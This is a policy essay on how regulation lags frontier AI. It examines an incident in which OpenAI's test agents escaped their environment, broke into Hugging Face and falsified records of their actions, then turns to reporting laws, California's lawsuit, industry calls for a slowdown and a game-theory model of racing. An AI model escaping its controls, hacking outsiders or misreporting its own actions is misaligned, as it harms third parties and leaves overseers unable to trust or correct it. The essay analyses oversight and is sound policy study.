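| A catastrophic risk that comes about | If it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does $1 billion of damage |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls | If it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe |

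Nobody was killed or injured at Hugging Face, and nobody has suggested that the damage approached $1 billion, so the only remaining ground for requiring a report was deception. Some agents did falsify records of what they had done, and a cautious company might have filed a report. But OpenAI would first have had to decide that the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and LawAI doubts that any developer can make that judgement with confidence. If a foreign government stole the weights of OpenAI's best model, the company might not have to report that either.

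The law also covers only incidents that involve a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI has not published how many operations it used to train its research model. As training becomes more efficient, companies will build equally capable models with fewer operations than that.

The state would have learned little even from a mandatory report. As LawAI points out, a company only has to state when the incident happened, why the law covers it and whether the model was in internal use, along with a description that can be "short and plain". SB 53 does not let the state's emergency services office, which receives the reports, demand a follow-up. The quarterly summaries are a poor substitute because they contain only the assessments that the company chose to make, so a company that looks less hard for risks has less to disclose.

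### The grey zone in Europe

OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about the breach, but it is much less clear whether it had to. The AI Act requires makers of the riskiest models to report "serious incidents", but its drafters wrote that definition for finished products, before they added rules for the models inside them. An incident counts as serious if it leads to death or serious injury, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property might fit the Hugging Face breach, and in this part of the Act "property" seems to mean physical objects.

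The Commission tries to close the gap in its guidelines by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, has a similar clause covering breaches to which a company's model contributed, even indirectly. Neither document binds a court, but LawAI thinks a judge should accept the Commission's reading because incident reports are meant to warn regulators about large-scale risks.

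It is also unclear how far the Act covers unreleased models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the research model behind most of the attack was never released. GPT-5.6 Sol was released on 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. LawAI argues that Sol's part in the attack brought the whole incident under the Act, including what the research model did. If OpenAI had released Sol a week later, or had tested only the research model, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker. It makes little sense for the duty to depend on the release date of a model that played a minor part.

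OpenAI did not report a separate incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The company has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The AI Office learned about the most famous incident from OpenAI, but it can't rely on the company to report future ones.

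### Would SB 1047 have made a difference?

Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. The bill's text partly supports him. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of a developer's controls, even if nobody was hurt. The duties to write a safety plan and to be able to shut a model down applied before training, so it would not have mattered that OpenAI never released the research model.

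There is also a good case that the bill would have made little difference. Its ban on dangerous use exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and the agents were being trained and evaluated. An incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that stealing the answers to a test did not. The 72-hour deadline would have added little in July, because OpenAI disclosed the incident two days after its alarm.

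The deadline might have mattered more in May. The 72 hours would have started once the company knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the managers who needed that information never got it. A company that faces a $100 million penalty for a late report has a strong reason to make sure its engineers tell its lawyers when something strange happens, though it is impossible to know whether OpenAI's engineers would have recognised what they had seen.

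| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties before release | A safety plan, security and a means of shutdown | A published plan and quarterly summaries | Disputed |
| Was the breach reportable? | Probably | No, according to the state | Probably, if courts accept the Commission's reading |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

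Newsom's objection about size is also somewhat stronger now than when he vetoed the bill. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon, and a law that covered only the largest models would miss many of them. The incident therefore strengthens the case for a law like SB 1047 but doesn't show that its threshold was right. Newsom has partly changed his mind. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch", which was part of the bill he vetoed.

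### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

OpenAI had already proposed changes to SB 53 on 21 August, a month after disclosing the breach. It wanted the law to make companies monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to set stronger security requirements throughout development. By then the company had paused some of its own work.

Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the suspicion that OpenAI was protecting its lead. The company had admitted that its new safeguards were expensive and had delayed its research. A large firm can absorb this more easily than a small rival, so a law that required the same safeguards of everyone could work in OpenAI's favour, which is a common route to regulatory capture. OpenAI's motives may have been mixed, but its proposal was sound. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, and legislators could limit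 any new duties in the same way. The proposal would also have required OpenAI to watch for the kind of events that had just embarrassed it.

### California's lawsuit

In August, 15 state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI without waiting for a new law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said the company had "released" an experimental model, though OpenAI says it never did. The mistake is easy to make, since most people hear about a model only when a company starts selling it.

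California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had an advantage over the others because in 2025 he had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in exchange for binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he had opened an investigation by early September. On 1 October he revealed that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*).

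On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI under two old, general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances, such as polluted rivers. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

Much of the story behind the suit is undisputed because OpenAI itself reported that its agents escaped from their test and broke into other companies' systems, and that its staff missed earlier signs. No court has tested Bonta's further allegations. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed, and that its public promises about safety were deceptive. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told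 Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta claims that OpenAI then answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted emails.

OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. It said it had published reports, notified organisations and strengthened safeguards, and it promised to keep working with Bonta's office. Other companies have had similar incidents, but that is a weak defence to a charge of deceiving the public, which depends on what OpenAI itself promised and knew.

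The suit shows how awkward it is to apply a general law to a new danger. The penalty for unfair practices is up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. OpenAI would owe up to $200,000 if the judge counted each of the 80 alleged escapes, or up to $2.5 billion if the judge counted each misled customer and there were a million of them. It is hard for companies to plan around a range that wide. The case may also take years, and the law contains no standard for a safe test, so a judge would have to invent one.

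Criminal law is no easier to apply. The main American law against hacking was written for people who break into computers on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. LawAI thinks prosecutors have a plausible argument but would have to persuade a court on hard questions about intent and corporate responsibility. It wants Congress to extend the law to companies that recklessly let their agents hack into other computers.

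The kind of liability that Tucker and colleagues favour has the great advantage that nobody has to predict the danger. It also gives companies a reason to be careful even where no inspector would look. But a victim has to know whom to sue. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, then learned from OpenAI whose agents were responsible. A less forthcoming company might have kept quiet. Liability also works better for harms such as a stolen password than for a pandemic, whose damage no company could pay for.

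### The expert report

Newsom's order of 18 September had also asked a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI laws. The group included Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, who once ran the White House science office. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises their report, which the state published on 18 November. The experts recommended that the state set minimum safety standards for all AI developers, and that independent testers check models during training and development as well as after release. They also recommended requiring companies to report more kinds of incident and allowing the state to order a company to shut down a model in an emergency.

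The report also proposes letting the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This happens entirely inside a company, so a law that applied only once a model was released would not cover it.

None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act on legislation that month, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Some supporters wanted Newsom to call a special session of the legislature instead of waiting. Rob Reich of Stanford, one of the experts, complained that AI companies' models get less oversight than their employee cafeterias.

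### Danger before release

Reich's comparison is apt because a cafeteria can poison only the people who eat there. Most product laws begin to apply at the point of sale for a similar reason. A medicine that stays in the laboratory, for example, harms no patients. But an AI agent that is connected to a network, or can find a way onto one, may harm outsiders before anyone buys it.

The risk can be higher before release than after it. Testers want to know the most that a model can do, so they remove the safeguards that customers will face. OpenAI ran the July tests with reduced safeguards for this reason, and the AI Act requires companies to attack their own models. Developers also know a new model least well during testing. A law that applies only from release therefore doesn't yet cover the model when it is likely to be at its most capable and least restrained.

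Regulators have dealt with this problem in other industries. After thalidomide, American regulators began to oversee drug trials as well as drug sales. A university that runs a small nuclear reactor for research needs a licence, even though it sells no electricity.

Companies could fairly object that testing makes models safer and that burdensome rules would lead to less of it. A large developer also runs too many experiments for officials to approve each one. A rule could instead require companies to isolate and monitor models under test, stop the test if one escapes, and report the escape. OpenAI has since adopted stricter versions of several of these measures, so they are evidently practical.

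LawAI recommends that California require companies to report observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not they cause harm. Companies would not have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe first. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's models, including small, unreleased and half-trained ones. Officials could add new kinds of reportable incident without a new law and could compel companies to produce records and witnesses.

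If such a rule had been in force in May with SB 53's 15-day deadline, and OpenAI had spotted the first unauthorised internet access on the day it happened, 26 May, it would have had to report it by 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The state could then have asked why the tests were still running, and OpenAI's managers would have had to find out.

The report might also have gone unread. California's emergency services office has more experience with wildfires and earthquakes than with AI agents, and would need staff who could tell a harmless glitch from a warning sign. A small expert team could handle eighty reports from one company, but without such a team the reports would be useless to the office. LawAI suggests letting the office hire outside experts for investigations. Companies would also learn more from their rivals' accidents if the state could pass on confidential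 warnings, which SB 53 does not allow.

A rule that covered internal use would still have to define the term. An agent that writes code for a company's staff, a model halfway through training and a model shared with a few trusted partners are all unreleased, but they pose different levels of risk to outsiders. The simplest test may be what the model could reach if its controls failed. By that test, a model on an isolated computer would need little oversight, but thousands of agents that could reach the internet after a single failure would need a lot, whether or not the company planned to release them.

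### The dates

The dates below start when agents in OpenAI's tests first reached the internet without permission. No California law written for AI yet requires a company to contain a model during testing, or to report an escape that injures no one. The last column shows the lag if the court agrees with Bonta that the state's general business laws covered the danger from the start. The subpoena counts as the first enforcement, for the same reason that the Commission's formal requests counted in Europe. No court has yet penalised OpenAI for the breach.

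| Stage | Under AI law in California | Response lag | Under general business law | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger existed: test agents reached the internet | May 2026 | – | May 2026 | – |
| An authority knew: OpenAI disclosed the breach | July 2026 | 2 months | July 2026 | 2 months |
| A binding rule applied | Not by early December 2026 | More than 6 months and growing | Long before 2026 | None |
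| First enforced | Not by early December 2026 | More than 6 months and growing | By October 2026: Bonta's subpoena | About 4 months |

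## AI companies that ask to be slowed down

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have held back some of their work for a few weeks at a time.

Some of the largest AI companies now say that they want limits and cannot slow down enough by themselves. This complicates the idea that companies outrun regulators because they want to be left alone. These companies may be right, or they may be trying to shape the rules in their favour, or both.

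### How the leaders came to ask

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking for a pause in large AI experiments. Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. In January 2026 Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* gave another reason for doubt, which was that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies slowed down.

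By June, Amodei wanted much stricter laws, though not yet slower AI development. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that Anthropic had at first supported only transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take. He cited the Collingridge dilemma to defend that caution. He thought Claude Mythos Preview and other recent evidence had ended the case for waiting.

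He proposed that outside testers check every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, but he would also accept private testers licensed by the government. The law would limit this power to those four risks and guard against political favouritism. That same month, the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models without publishing its reasons, which was an example of what he feared.

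On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the number had passed 1,200 by the next day. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

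The letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but the letter did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. One such tool might be a way to check how much computing a rival is using for training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In its own statement, which thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces, OpenAI was vaguer about timing, saying the world would need to slow AI down "at some point in the future".

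Amodei thought that point had come by 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the Hugging Face breach had alarmed him. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of equally disobedient but more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

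He also wrote that extra time would be more useful now than in 2023, because current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. He said that another year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan began with each company giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei conceded that some agreements between companies would be "legally challenging" without the government's help. The likely obstacle is competition law, because a court might well treat an agreement between AI companies to slow down as a cartel, just as it might if two carmakers agreed to delay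 their new models.

### The replies

*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects other executives' responses. Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." Altman said that slowing down would be "well worth this cost", though he expected progress to remain rapid. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Hassabis wanted new models to be checked by a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. He expected that the AI industry would have to pay for the new body. Musk wanted competitors to review each other's models for a week or two before release, because he doubted that officials knew enough to judge them. Competitors would look hard for faults, but they would also profit from any delay they caused.

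Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed with the call to slow down. Zuckerberg argued that each company already has an incentive to train its models safely, since it faces "significant liability" if they cause harm. Huang said that no new laws were needed, and that each company should set its own pace until it was confident of releasing something the market would appreciate. Market pressure works well when a chatbot gives bad advice, because annoyed customers can leave, but it does less to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, which could not have avoided OpenAI's agents by switching to another provider.

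Days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei's call for a slowdown met hostility in Washington. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, but he signed the voluntary accord with six companies before the end of the month.

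### What the companies did

OpenAI had already announced on 18 August a two-week pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The pause covered some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns scores for its results. A month later, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. That pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

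OpenAI changed its procedures before and after resuming work. Its frontier models now train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Before a model moves from research to employee use or public release, staff must write a safety case, an argument from evidence that the model is safe, and pass a review. These changes are improvements, but OpenAI paused because its controls had failed, rather than slowing down in advance so that safety work could keep up.

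On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay that it said no incident had caused. It postponed its next model's pre-training, the long early stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, from November to January at the earliest. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), more than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, including several senior leaders of capabilities research. That is about 2% of the company's employees. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

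Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Safety researchers could still use it during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days.

The length of the wait makes a large difference. Suppose a company finishes such a model every 90 days. After a 14-day wait, each model can spend 76 days helping to build its successors before a newer one replaces it. After a 60-day wait it has only 30 days, and after a 90-day wait it has none. Research would continue even then, because the company could keep using the previous model. Amodei described the shorter wait as an experiment and said it might grow longer. A day before he announced it, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement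 for a leap in its Gemini model's ability.

Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and the agents OpenAI was testing in July are good evidence for that.

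### Why a firm may race although it fears the result

Executives could be lying about their fears, but a company might also race towards an outcome it sincerely wants to avoid. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model of how this happens. In it, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins.

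Suppose one team has a skill of 0.7 and the other 0.5, and each thinks that losing would be as bad as a disaster. The weaker team cuts its safety to zero to have any chance of winning. The stronger team can then have a safety level of only about 0.2 and still win, which in this model means an 80% chance of disaster. If the teams were equally skilled, the winner's safety level would be zero.

In this model each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to the other, but real companies watch their rivals and can change speed. Twelve days after Amodei's September essay, Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), which models firms that can react to each other. They asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

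Each firm chooses a speed between zero and one at every moment. At full speed, its capability rises by one unit a year. A safety threshold, which represents how much capability people know how to handle, rises more slowly, by g units a year. There is no risk while neither firm exceeds the threshold. Once the leading firm exceeds it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means keeping level with the threshold.

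A firm's profit grows at a rate of α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at a rate of β for each unit of its rival's. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3, and a firm's capability rises half as fast when it paces as when it races (g = 0.5). If both firms race, their profits grow at 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.2 a year. If both pace, their profits grow at half that rate, or 0.1 a year.

To compare the two, a firm needs to know what each stream of future profit is worth today. It values later profits less, at a discount rate r, which is 0.3 here. Let λ be the hazard, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes while capability is above the threshold. If profit starts at 1 and grows at a steady rate, its total value today is 1 divided by (the discount rate plus the hazard minus the growth rate). The two choices are therefore worth:

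- Racing together: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)), which is 1 / (0.1 + λ)
- Pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β)), which is 1 / 0.2, or 5 years of current profit

Pacing is at least as good when its denominator is no larger than the one for racing. Cancelling r from both sides leaves this condition:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left-hand side is the risk the firms take by racing, and the right-hand side is the extra profit growth they get from it. With these numbers, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

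| | Hazard of 0.05 | Hazard of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster within ten years if both race | 39% | 86% |
| Value of racing together, in years of current profit | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Value of pacing together | 5 | 5 |
| What both firms prefer | Racing | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.05, two firms that fully understand the danger would both choose a 39% chance of destroying their businesses within ten years, because they would consider the profits in the meantime worth the risk. If the disaster also killed people who owned no shares in either firm, the firms would not count those deaths in their decision. An agreement between the firms would not help, since neither wants one, and both would have reason to lobby against a law that slowed them down.

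The calculation is simple because it assumes the hazard stays the same however far capability gets above the threshold. In the full model the hazard can rise with that distance, so Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same amount. The condition then has the same form.

### Why wanting to slow down is not enough

At a hazard of 0.2, both firms would be better off pacing. Suppose, though, that each had to choose a speed once and keep to it forever. The same method gives the value of each combination to the firm that is choosing:

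| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 5 | 1.8 |
| Firm races | 6.7 | 3.3 |

Each firm gains by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 3.3 instead of the 5 they would get if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. A firm that slows down alone falls behind without becoming safer, because the faster firm determines the danger to both.

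Firms can escape the race if they are able to react to each other. If both are pacing and one speeds up, the other can notice and speed up too, so the first firm ends up with about 3.3 instead of the 6.7 it would have got against a slow rival. Knowing this, both may keep to the slower speed out of self-interest. But a firm whose rival will race no matter what gets less by slowing down, so it races too. Both firms pacing and both firms racing are therefore equilibria, meaning neither firm can do better by changing its behaviour alone.

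A high enough hazard breaks the race. Consider a firm with a small lead that has just reached the safety threshold. Slowing down costs it α(1 − g), or 0.25, in profit growth, and removes the danger for as long as its lead lasts. If the hazard exceeds 0.25, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even against a rival who never does. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find three regions:

| Hazard | With these numbers | What firms do |
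|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.1 | They race, and lasting restraint is impossible |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.1 to 0.25 | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.25 | They can pace, and racing under all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium |

The companies' public statements make the most sense in the middle region, where a firm wants to slow down but won't do so alone, and would benefit from a law that bound its rivals. Promises could also help there if they changed what each firm expected of the others. In the lowest region, a promise to slow down would be useless because every firm would want to break it.

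The region also depends on g, the speed of safety progress. If safety research advanced at 0.8 units a year instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.1. Pacing would then be possible at a hazard of 0.05, and at 0.2 a firm with a lead would have reason to slow down whatever its rival did. Paying for safety research could therefore make companies more willing to slow down, as well as making their models safer. It may not be enough by itself, because Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard rises gradually from zero as capability passes the threshold, firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

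### Hidden progress

Restraint depends on companies noticing when a rival speeds up. They use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough only months later. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model by assuming that capability becomes visible, and starts to affect profit and risk, only after a fixed lag.

During the lag, a firm can race in secret. With a one-year lag and the numbers above, it gains a lead of half a unit before its rival notices. If both then race at full speed, the rival never catches up, and the cheating firm's profits stay about 16% higher than if the two had raced from level positions. A longer lag makes cheating more tempting.

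The paper's formula gives the longest lag at which two firms would still keep to the slower speed:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 4 months |
| 0.15 | 1 year 10 months |
| 0.2 | 4 years 7 months |

Secrecy therefore does the most damage when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. Firms race even if they can see everything when the hazard is below 0.1, and they can pace no matter how long the lag is when it is above 0.25.

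Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for several weeks before announcing it, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Some employees have discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use, which would lengthen the lag. Anthropic's pause in releases would also lengthen it if the company keeps improving its internal models. A pause that protects the public from misuse can also leave rivals unsure what the company has built and make them more inclined to race.

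Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress. This would work only if rivals heard what the evaluators found. Anthropic redacted METR's October report to avoid helping competitors. But an evaluator could confirm that a company had kept to an agreed pace without revealing the company's methods.

Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities. In their model, a team that learns a rival is close behind can respond only by cutting safety before the race is decided. In the newer model, it can also respond later if the rival breaks an agreement. Transparency is therefore more useful once companies have an agreement to enforce. Without one, a company that announces how close it is to the leader may make the race more dangerous.

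### What the model leaves out

The numbers above are invented. Nobody has measured the hazard for real companies, and the executives disagree about it. If Amodei believes it is 0.2 and Huang believes it is close to zero, a model in which both firms know the true figure will overestimate how likely they are to cooperate. The company that worries least would race, and its rivals would have to decide whether to follow.

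The model also has only two firms, while the real race has at least half a dozen, including several in China. With more firms, each would have to watch more rivals, and one that refused to slow down could undo the restraint of all the others. Amodei's own timetable leaves little time for a slowdown. He thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

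Some of the assumptions make the model too pessimistic. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, but many people at AI companies would presumably care about a catastrophe even if it didn't reduce their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms counted any of the losses to society. The safety threshold also rises at a fixed rate in the model, but Anthropic can raise it faster by moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Development is also free in the model, so slowing down saves a company no money.

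On the other hand, Anthropic's fixed computing bills make slowing down more expensive than it is in the model. A company that needs revenue soon also cares less about distant dangers, which makes racing more attractive in the version of the model where risk grows with capability.

In the model, a regulator could help by making companies' internal progress visible and by penalising a company that breaks away from the rest. The model cannot show that real companies meet the conditions under which they would want such help.

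### Who would benefit from a slower race

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law much stricter than anything now in force in the United States. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers could block training as well as release. The law would also require embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a new model could help improve the next, and it would ban companies from passing certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety.

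Critics suspect that rules like these would mainly protect the companies that asked for them. Fudenberg and Koh cite two such warnings, Cory Doctorow's book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026) and Ben Horowitz's essay *The fight over open source AI* (2026). The two men are unlikely allies, since Doctorow is a writer who has campaigned for years against the power of large technology companies, while Horowitz co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that helped pay for the campaign against state AI laws.

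Rules that slow AI development can help the large companies that ask for them, most familiarly through the cost of compliance. Suppose testing, evaluators and secure computing cost $50 million a year. Anthropic spends more than that on computing every day, but the bill could put a young competitor out of business. A speed limit could also preserve the companies' current ranking, since the leader stays ahead if they all slow down equally. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, Anthropic was in the lead, making a profit and preparing to sell its shares.

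Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can't control a model after its release, so they might be unable to comply with rules written for companies that can. In July many technology companies signed a letter defending such models, and Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban. But Amodei did ask for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is one of the cheapest ways for a weaker company to catch up.

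Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers the complaint about compliance costs. A competitor small enough for $50 million to matter would be exempt. But if the exemption relied on a computing threshold like the EU's, the rules would cover more and more small companies as the technology advanced, unless someone raised the threshold.

The complaint about the speed limit is harder to answer, because a limit would help Anthropic keep its lead even if small companies were exempt. But some of the proposed rules, such as a power to stop internal training, would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI before companies further behind. A company that simply wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to ask for that power.

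Meta and Nvidia opposed the rules, which is evidence against the claim that the rules simply benefit large companies. But it does not settle the question, because their opposition also fits their own interests. Meta is trying to catch up, so it has reason to oppose a slowdown, and Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies are racing.

The AI Daily Brief lists another criticism, that the industry is asking Washington to stop work it could stop by itself. The prisoner's dilemma is a good reply for measures that would put a company at a large disadvantage if it acted alone. In the example above, a company that slowed down alone would lose almost half the value it could expect from racing. But a company would lose far less by taking many other precautions. OpenAI did not need a law or its rivals' agreement to cut its training runs off from the internet, and it could have done so before July.

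Companies can also easily support a law that hasn't been written yet. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a detailed bill, about a week before California's legislature passed it in August 2024. Better evidence of the companies' sincerity will come when Congress or a state writes a detailed bill with a real chance of passing, and they have to say which clauses they want removed.

Karpf accepts much of Amodei's warning about commercial pressure and concludes that people like Amodei should have less power over the response. Satya Nadella of Microsoft similarly said that a handful of companies should not control the process. Limiting the companies' power seems the best response to the danger of capture. Legislators can take the companies' evidence seriously and still choose the thresholds, testers and penalties themselves. Hassabis's industry-funded standards body would carry the greatest risk of capture,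 unless the law fixed the fees and gave companies no say over its staff. Drug companies similarly help pay for the FDA's reviews but don't run the agency.

### The dates

The danger is that AI speeds up its own development faster than people can make it safe. The dates below start in June 2026 because Amodei wrote that progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer, though a later date would also be reasonable. Amodei says that models cannot yet build their successors without human help, so the worst form of the danger may not have begun. By late July, Altman had told the US government, which is the authority in the table, about the need for pacing. The company pauses and the September accord do not count as binding rules, and no American law limits how quickly a company may use one model to build the next.

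| Stage | Date | Response lag |
|---|---|---|
| Danger existed: AI began to speed up its own development sharply | June 2026 | – |
| An authority knew: Altman had discussed pacing with the White House | By July 2026 | 1 month |
| A binding rule applied | Not by early December 2026 | About 6 months and growing |
| First enforced | Not by early December 2026 | About 6 months and growing |

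## How the Chinese and US governments use their power over AI companies

In February 2026 the US government gave Anthropic three days to change the terms on which it sold its models to the military, then told every federal agency to stop using them. China's government acted just as abruptly in November 2020, when it halted Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Both companies were rich and well connected. Since governments can move fast against even these companies, something other than weakness must explain why rules on frontier AI are slow.

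### Ant Group's share sale

Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, ran Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users. It planned to raise more than $34 billion by selling shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. On 24 October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, told an audience of senior officials and bankers that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and Ant's executives. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the share sale.

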